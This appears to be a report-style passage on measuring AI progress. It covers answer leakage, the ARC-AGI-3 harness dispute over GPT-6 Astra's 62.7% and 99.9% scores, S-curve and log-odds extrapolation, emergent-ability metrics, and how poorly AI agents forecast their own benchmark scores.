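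o4-mini's result on Humanity's Last Exam can't separate these two effects, or separate either of them from the effect of Python. A small leak would be enough to produce the whole gain. Suppose the model had found the answers to 4% of the questions, and that these were no easier or harder than the rest. It would already have solved 14.3% of them without help, so its score would have risen by

0.04 × 85.7 = 3.4 points

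which equals the reported gain. This doesn't show that o4-mini found any answers online, and calculation and honest research probably account for at least part of the gain. But anyone who wants to treat the 3.4 points as evidence of research skill first has to rule out a leak of that size. The same leak on AIME would have added only 0.3 points, because o4-mini could already solve nearly all the problems. Leaked answers therefore distort scores most on the hardest benchmarks, where models still fail most questions.

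Testers can check for leakage by blocking the websites that host the benchmark and running the model again. The fall in the score is an estimate of how much those sites contributed. It probably underestimates the leakage, because people copy questions into papers, forum posts and other datasets that the tester doesn't know about. Blocking too many sites overestimates it, because the model also loses pages that it could have used legitimately. Testers can also check the log of each run for pages that contained the question.

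Blocking websites during a test doesn't help if the answers were in the model's training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from two older benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a system has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of digits without naming the benchmark or saying which digit stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the benchmark's own code. The foundation concludes that ARC tasks were well represented in the training data. Its use of the code is good evidence that the model had learned the format, but it doesn't show that the private test questions were in the training data.

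The most reliable defence is to keep the questions secret, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath. The foundation also kept most of its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, secret. It published only 25 of the 135 games, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. It also made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less. Models play 55 of the private games through their developers' servers, which leaves a small risk of leakage, and the foundation reserves the other 55 for a competition.

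### What the ARC-AGI-3 games test

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the clearest case of a harness changing a score. The ARC Prize Foundation hired game developers to make small puzzle games that resemble no existing ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one maze-like game, the player has to discover that some shapes are guards and that others patrol along a route.

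The designers wanted to test how well a player explores, works out the rules, recognises what counts as winning, and plans the moves to get there. They left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so that general knowledge would be of little use. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. A program that presses buttons at random should win a level less than once in 10,000 tries, although the designers accepted better odds in the tutorials, such as 1 in 355 in one game.

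The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If people need *h* moves for a level and the model needs *a*, its score for that level is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes 20 moves where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A level that it doesn't finish counts as zero. Later levels weigh more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

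To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, which is true for that level because a slower solution would have earned less than 4%. But if stopping also ends the game, the model cannot score on later levels, which count for more.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The designers dropped games that didn't meet this standard. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average person would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. The human number of moves, *h*, is the median among only those who finished the level. A model that scores 100% is therefore much better at these games than the average tester.

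At release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the private games, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model could score about 0.5% by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 games and finishing nothing else.

### The case for a minimal harness

The official test gave every model the same short instruction, to play the game and win. On each later turn, the model received its whole previous reply, including any notes it wrote. The test provided no tools, though the foundation couldn't see whether a company's servers used any.

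The foundation did this because it wanted to measure how well a system copes with something new. People came to its testing centre without preparation, whereas a harness can contain a lot of preparation by its designers and, in the extreme case, even the answers. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

The foundation also paid researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation inferred that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play well when the harness supplied the strategy, so a score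 of zero without a harness didn't mean that the model would fail in every set-up.

Adding components to a system doesn't always improve its score. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one of the three prizewinning entries in the first round of the foundation's competition included many extra components but had its best run with all of them turned off. The entry's author also found that results on the public games did not predict the final ranking well.

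The foundation still saw some value in harness research. It set up a separate leaderboard for such systems and expected the most general ideas to end up inside the companies' own products. It argued that step-by-step reasoning had followed that path, from outside researchers' prompts for GPT-3 to OpenAI's o1. Within four months, OpenAI argued that two features of its products had already followed the same path.

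### What OpenAI changed in July 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% on 9 July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.16% on 24 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was time to test the model only at High reasoning effort, so its best possible score may have been higher.

Five days later OpenAI published a reply, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which argues that the official harness had kept its model from using its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before it gives a visible reply, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its earlier moves and short notes, but not the plans that had led to them. For example, if it worked out on move 12 that touching an orange tile opens a door but didn't include this in its reply, it would have to work it out again on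 move 13.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids, even at one character per cell. In one public game, people need about 50 moves for the sixth level alone. A model that saw one grid per move would no longer have the first grids in its record by the end of a level that long.

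OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next, and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, instead of deleting old text. With these two changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change, so their individual effects are unknown.

The Decoder reported this as a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5. The comparison is weak, because Opus 5's 30.16% came from the harder private games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on those games with the official harness. If the new settings had multiplied that score by the same factor of 2.9, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5. Opus 5 might also have improved with a better memory. The experiment is much stronger evidence about the harness than about which model was better.

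Chollet largely accepted the point about the harness. He said that harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were still not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were acceptable. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

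### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, the foundation tested it on the private games with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI had done in July. Neither harness lets the model run code or includes instructions on how to play.

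The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before each reply:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
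| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort because each is the best result for its harness. At the same level of effort, the scores differ by 36 to 81 points.

A larger inference budget can't explain the gain, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time with the adapter. These figures exclude the games that Astra solved only with the adapter, where the savings may have been different.

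With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference to the score. The six scores are within about 3 points of each other, and each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so High's higher score doesn't show that it is better than Max. In the Standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Surprisingly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no private reasoning as it did at the low reasoning setting. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At the low setting, it would do some of that thinking in private and lose it after each move. The foundation doesn't test this explanation, but it fits what OpenAI found in July.

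### Which of the two scores is comparable

The foundation treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Each model has all the information it needs and must decide for itself what to write down. The foundation also believes a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

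The Standard harness is arguably not neutral. OpenAI's models can see their earlier reasoning during training, and a model trained to write everything important in its replies would lose less in this harness. The same interface can therefore handicap one company's models more than another's. The comparison with people also favours the adapter in one respect, since a person playing a game remembers why she made her last move. But the human testers had no scratch pad, while even the Standard harness allows written notes.

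The Standard score is still better for forecasting the effect of training, because earlier records used a similar interface. On that scale, the record rose from 0.5% in March to 7.8% and then 30.16% in July, and to 62.7% in September. The 99.9% score is more useful for judging what OpenAI's customers can do with Astra, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. The difference is 92 points, but it falls to 55 when both models use the standard harness. The other 37 points came from switching Astra to the adapter.

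With similar memory settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games, so Astra's near-perfect score needed a much better model as well as a better harness. TNW's headline therefore overstates the harness's role.

### Is ARC-AGI-3 saturated?

Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which leaves almost no room for a higher score, so OpenAI is right that this result reaches the benchmark's ceiling. With the Standard harness, Astra still fell 37 points short of that ceiling.

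Before the launch, the foundation that made the test had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they could solve. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort instead used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation now thinks that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had not published a probability for its earlier view, so its error can't be measured in the way used for the MATH forecasts. In a statement that OpenAI published with the model, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

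The foundation declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system had this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real work. According to the benchmark's paper, a developer could also raise its score by training a model on many similar invented games. A high score alone can't rule that out, even on private games, although the differences between the public and private sets make such training less effective.

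The efficiency score also doesn't account for cost. If the $18,817 for the best run covered all 55 private games, Astra cost about $342 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so Astra was roughly 20 times as expensive. It would not have met the requirement in AI Digest's FrontierMath question that a system cost no more than a person.

The foundation also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In the maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The foundation describes these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter. The results show what a model can do with code in an unfamiliar game, but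 Astra had already scored 99.9% without code, so code could hardly have raised its score.

Other models have caught up since September. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November. The list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Its entry for Astra is 99.95%, which matches the Provider Adapter result, so the November scores may not be comparable with 62.7%.

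Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored similarly on the older ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but they scored 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Without knowing the harness behind each score, nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from the models.

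## Trend extrapolation and how to test whether a jump is real

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, more than double the record of six weeks earlier. Whether that was surprising depends on what score people could reasonably have expected from earlier results. Trend extrapolation estimates that score by extending a curve through past scores. Anyone can also run it on old data and measure its error, which is hard to do with human forecasters.

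### S-curves and log-odds

A straight line through rising scores eventually passes 100%. Researchers therefore usually fit an S-curve, which starts flat near 0%, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens again near 100%:

*y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*ax* + *b*)))

Here *y* is the score as a fraction, and *x* is the release date or the logarithm of the computing power used to train the model. The researcher chooses *a* and *b* to fit the data. The equation can also take this form:

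ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *ax* + *b*

The left side is the log-odds of the score, so an S-curve in percentages is a straight line in log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Scores of 27%, 12% and 5% have log-odds of -1, -2 and -3.

The MATH record rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. In log-odds, it rose from −2.60 to 0.01 over nearly 16 months, or about 0.165 a month. Another year at that rate would have brought the log-odds to about 2.0, or 88%, but the actual result in June 2023 was 69.6%. An S-curve can always match two points exactly, so this error could not have been detected from the fit. Steinhardt assumed that progress would slow and forecast 71%, which was much closer.

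Extrapolation is even less reliable from the flat bottom of the curve. Suppose the best model solves 1 of 100 problems one year and 2 the next. Continuing the line for four more years gives 25%. If the second model had solved 3 problems, the same calculation would give 73%.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen used training compute to predict scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that he found forecasting especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that he could predict the average over many tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict partly because errors on different tasks cancel out.

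### One measure of ability across benchmarks

A single benchmark says little about models that score near 0% or 100% on it. Researchers can get around this by combining many benchmarks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores for 77 models on eight common benchmarks. They found that one weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages for about 97%. They then predicted the score *y* on another benchmark from these three averages, *S*₁ to *S*₃:

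ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) ≈ *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*

Within a family of models that share a design and training method, each *S* rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. But some families get more ability from the same compute than others, so compute alone is a poor guide for comparing models from different developers.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps. They fitted it to the models with less training compute and predicted the scores of the others. The predictions had much lower squared errors than predictions based on compute, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. The team also published its formulas in May 2024, and by September they had predicted the results of newer models well. The team's tests on two agent benchmarks are much weaker evidence, because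 they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other.

The method also predicted how much step-by-step prompting and voting over five answers would improve the scores of larger models. Those two techniques contributed to the 2022 surprise on MATH, but nobody could have fitted such a formula before researchers had tried them. The method also requires a model's scores on other benchmarks, so it can estimate how a new model will do on one more test, but not what the record will be on a future date.

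The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar idea and puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is larger when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated ability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

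Steady progress on this scale can look like a jump on a single benchmark. For example, on an invented benchmark with *D* = 2.5 and *α* = 3, a best model with an ability of 1.45 scores 4%. If the best model's ability then rises by 0.55 a year, the top score rises to 18%, 54% and 86% over the next three years. The score gains 14 points in the first year and 36 in the second, although ability rises by the same amount each year.

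The index is less reliable for the newest benchmarks because most models score close to zero on them. The paper warns that this probably makes the estimated difficulty too high, in which case forecasts based on that estimate would be too low. A single ability score also doesn't show where a model is specialised. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall ability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. A surprising result on one benchmark may therefore mean that a developer concentrated on that kind of task.

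### Measuring the error on old data

In a backtest, a researcher fits a method to data from before a past date and compares its predictions with what happened next. Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 models and six benchmarks, including the hardest MATH problems. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second. Then they fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

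They compared direct S-curves with two-step methods, which first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it to a score. One such measure was a weighted average like that of Ruan and colleagues. The other was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives the root mean square error for record-setting models, in percentage points:

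| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct S-curve | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through weighted average of benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The two-step methods don't change the shape of the curve. If ability rises in a straight line over time and the score is an S-curve in ability, the score is also an S-curve over time. The two-step methods may do better because they can use every model to estimate how ability relates to scores, instead of only the few that set records.

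A forecast a year ahead would probably have larger errors than these, since some of the test periods lasted only two months. There were also few record-setting models to test.

### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks, with separate forecasts for simple and heavily engineered agents. Their simple agent had two command-line tools and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For heavily engineered agents, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

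| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, heavily engineered agent | Record at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecasts for heavily engineered agents were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. AI Digest's survey respondents made almost the same errors, with median forecasts of 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench.

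The curve for SWE-bench Verified assumed that a perfect score was possible. If some of the benchmark's problems have faulty tests, the true ceiling is lower and the curve will overshoot. By early 2025, developers had put much less work into harnesses for Cybench than for SWE-bench Verified, so the past data couldn't show how much further work would add. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their method ignored models trained to reason at length, such as o1, so its forecasts might be too low.

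The forecasts for simple agents are harder to check, because a fair test would run the newer models in the same simple harness. But a simple agent can't have beaten the record, which is the best score from any set-up, so the forecasts were at most 27 points too low on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and may have been accurate.

The same method predicted that heavily engineered agents would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and simple ones around January 2028. By this estimate, a better harness raises scores as much as nearly two years of model improvements. The method also predicted a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The record passed 1 about a year before the central date. That was inside the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so the result is only weak evidence that the method is accurate.

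### Jumps produced by the choice of metric

Some jumps may come from how researchers score answers. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and small ones lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes performance on these abilities as staying at chance level up to a certain scale and then rising well above it. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps were a "mirage" caused by all-or-nothing scoring.

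Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each one right with the same independent probability, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer. As accuracy per digit rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the share of perfect answers rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%. A 19-point gain in accuracy per digit therefore raises the score by 79 points. Ruan and colleagues add that researchers had often tested only about five models across a huge range of sizes, which can make a steep but smooth curve look like a jump.

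Other researchers still find jumps after changing the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU at many stages of training, measuring both accuracy and the probability assigned to the correct option, which can rise smoothly. Both began to improve only after the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure.

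*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the statistic that Schaeffer's team used to decide what counts as a jump. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold, though the last step looks like a clear break. Even in log-odds, the last step is more than four times as large as either of the others (3.6, compared with 0.7 and 0.8). According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer's team acknowledged that some discontinuities might be genuine.

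A jump in an all-or-nothing score can also matter in practice, because a sum with nine of its ten digits correct is of little use to someone who needs the right answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute depends partly on what counts as mastering a task.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to explain the 2022 result on MATH. If every problem took five steps, all equally likely to be right, the records of 6.9%, 50.3% and 69.6% would correspond to accuracies per step of 59%, 87% and 93%. The first rise would still be much larger than the second. The scoring method may matter more on ARC-AGI-3, where halving the number of moves on a level can quadruple that level's score.

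### A test for a jump

A new record can be high because the model is better or because something else changed. To tell them apart, a tester should use the same benchmark version, tools, harness, budget and metric for the old and new models. She can then compare the remaining gain with the trend:

*z* = (*L*_new − *L*_trend) / √(*s*²_trend + *s*²_sample)

*L*_new is the log-odds of the new score, and *L*_trend is the trend's prediction for that date. *s*_trend is the method's typical error in backtests, measured in log-odds. *s*_sample is the uncertainty from the limited number of problems, roughly √(1/*k* + 1/(*n* − *k*)) if the model solves *k* of *n*. A *z* above about 2 is hard to explain as ordinary error, provided the backtests covered a similar length of time.

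FrontierMath Tier 4 shows why the benchmark version matters. The record rose from 3 of 48 problems in July 2025 to 18 of 48 in March 2026, or about 0.27 a month in log-odds. Extending that trend gives an expected score of 58% for June. Claude Fable 5 then solved 36 of 41 problems (88%), which is 1.66 above the trend in log-odds. With a sampling error of 0.48, *z* is about 3.5 before allowing for any error in the trend, so the result looks like a clear jump.

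But Epoch AI had corrected or removed 19 faulty problems in between. If no model could get credit for those, the earlier records were 3 and 18 of 29 sound problems. The trend is then 0.33 a month and gives 82% for June. Claude Fable 5 is only 0.49 above that, about one sampling error. On that assumption, the rise from 38% to 88% in three months was close to what the earlier scores implied. The calculation also assumes that the harness and budget stayed the same, and the trend is based on only two scores.

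MATH had almost no trend before 2022, so we can't calculate a useful *z* for that year's jump. The first part of the test still helps. Minerva scored 33.6% without the majority vote, which leaves 1.9 of the 2.6 rise in log-odds. The larger budget of 64 answers per problem therefore explains about a quarter of the jump.

Fixing the budget can be difficult. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when given up to an eighth of the full time limit, but lost by 10 at the full limit. A tester could therefore find either progress or decline between these two models, depending on the limit she chose. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four.

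### Where log-odds mislead

| Comparison | Scores | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH record, 2021 to 2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | 43.4 | 2.6 | Model, prompt, majority vote |
| MATH record, 2022 to 2023 | 50.3% to 69.6% | 19.3 | 0.8 | Model |
| ARC-AGI-3 record, standard harness, March to September 2026 | 0.5% to 62.7% | 62.2 | 5.8 | Model |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, best score in each harness | 62.7% to 99.9% | 37.2 | 6.4 | Harness, reasoning effort |
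| Astra on ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 62.7% to 98.6% | 35.9 | 3.7 | Harness |

Astra's two headline scores are weak evidence that the harness mattered more than the models. The gap between them is larger than the whole rise in the record over the previous six months in log-odds, but much smaller in percentage points. When Astra uses the same reasoning effort in both harnesses, the gap is below 5.8 percentage points at five of the six effort levels, and only 3.7 at maximum effort.

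The result changes so much because small differences in score near 0% or 100% make large differences in log-odds. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. A reported score of 99.9% could be anything from 99.85% to 99.95% before rounding, a range of 1.1 in log-odds, which is more than MATH's gain in the year to June 2023. Near 0%, if the ARC-AGI-3 record had started at 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the rise would have been 0.2 larger.

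Log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so statisticians often add half a success and half a failure to the counts. With this adjustment, a model that solves 40 of the 41 private problems of Tier 4 has log-odds of 3.3, and one that solves all 41 has 4.4, so a single problem still accounts for a difference of 1.1. Log-odds seem most useful between about 5% and 95%, where one percentage point changes them by at most about 0.2. Outside that range, a harder benchmark would be more informative than a different scale.

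### Costa's audit of the public data

Costa wanted to forecast when AI systems would reach various milestones, but concluded that the public data could not support the forecast without strong assumptions. He then audited the records of 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Estimates of training compute exist for all 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed ones. In his sample, METR's time horizons cover only closed systems. Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon, so a curve relating the two would be fitted to seven points.

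He also checked how a new version of a benchmark changes the measured trend. For seven systems that METR measured with both its old and new task sets, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A doubling time of five months would therefore become about four months, with no change in the models. The 95% interval is wide, from about 2-fold (almost no difference between the scales) to 2.6-fold.

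The choice between percentages and log-odds can also change what a comparison appears to show. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. In log-odds, a one-unit difference between systems on MMLU corresponded to 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, so the new test seemed harder by about the same amount for every system. In percentage points, this slope was 1.31, so the new test seemed to spread the systems further apart. Six systems are too few to settle the matter, since Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in such a slope would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

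The audit is a preprint by a single author, and its percentages describe his sample, not the whole field. For instance, 73% of its quantitative results come from METR, but he chose systems partly because they suited an analysis of compute and capability. He acknowledges that the sample isn't a census and that his simple regressions treat the old scores as exact. The shortage of systems with figures for both compute and capability is less likely to be a result of how he chose the sample, since developers often keep training compute secret.

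Costa wants forecasters to specify a backtest in advance and score it with proper scoring rules. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration, and recommends monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as extrapolate trends.

### AI systems' forecasts of scores

AI agents were poor at forecasting their own scores on OWE-Bench. The agents could test their work on some cases, but the benchmark scored it on hidden ones. After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the model its log and asked it to forecast the hidden score. All fourteen models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average. Their 80% intervals contained the actual score in only 55% of runs, and the score was below the interval in 44%.

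The models expected their work to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden, unfamiliar cases than on the visible ones, but it scored about 18 points lower. Even when they knew their scores on the visible cases, their forecasts were 18.5 points too high. They were better at comparing attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice among eight attempts would have given.

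Part of the optimism may come from how Cole and colleagues chose the tasks. They rejected any task on which a leading model got two-thirds of the way from the starting score to the estimated ceiling. A model whose forecasts were accurate for engineering tasks in general would therefore still have been too optimistic about these.

Forecasting how a finished run will score is also different from forecasting next year's record. The closest evidence on forecasting records concerns scientific advances rather than benchmark scores. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether and when specific advances would happen. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and the dates it predicted were on average 9.5 months too late.

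The late dates are weaker evidence of pessimism than they look, because Wu and colleagues built the questions from advances that had already happened by March 2026. A forecast could be many years too late but not many years too early, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would probably have been late on average.
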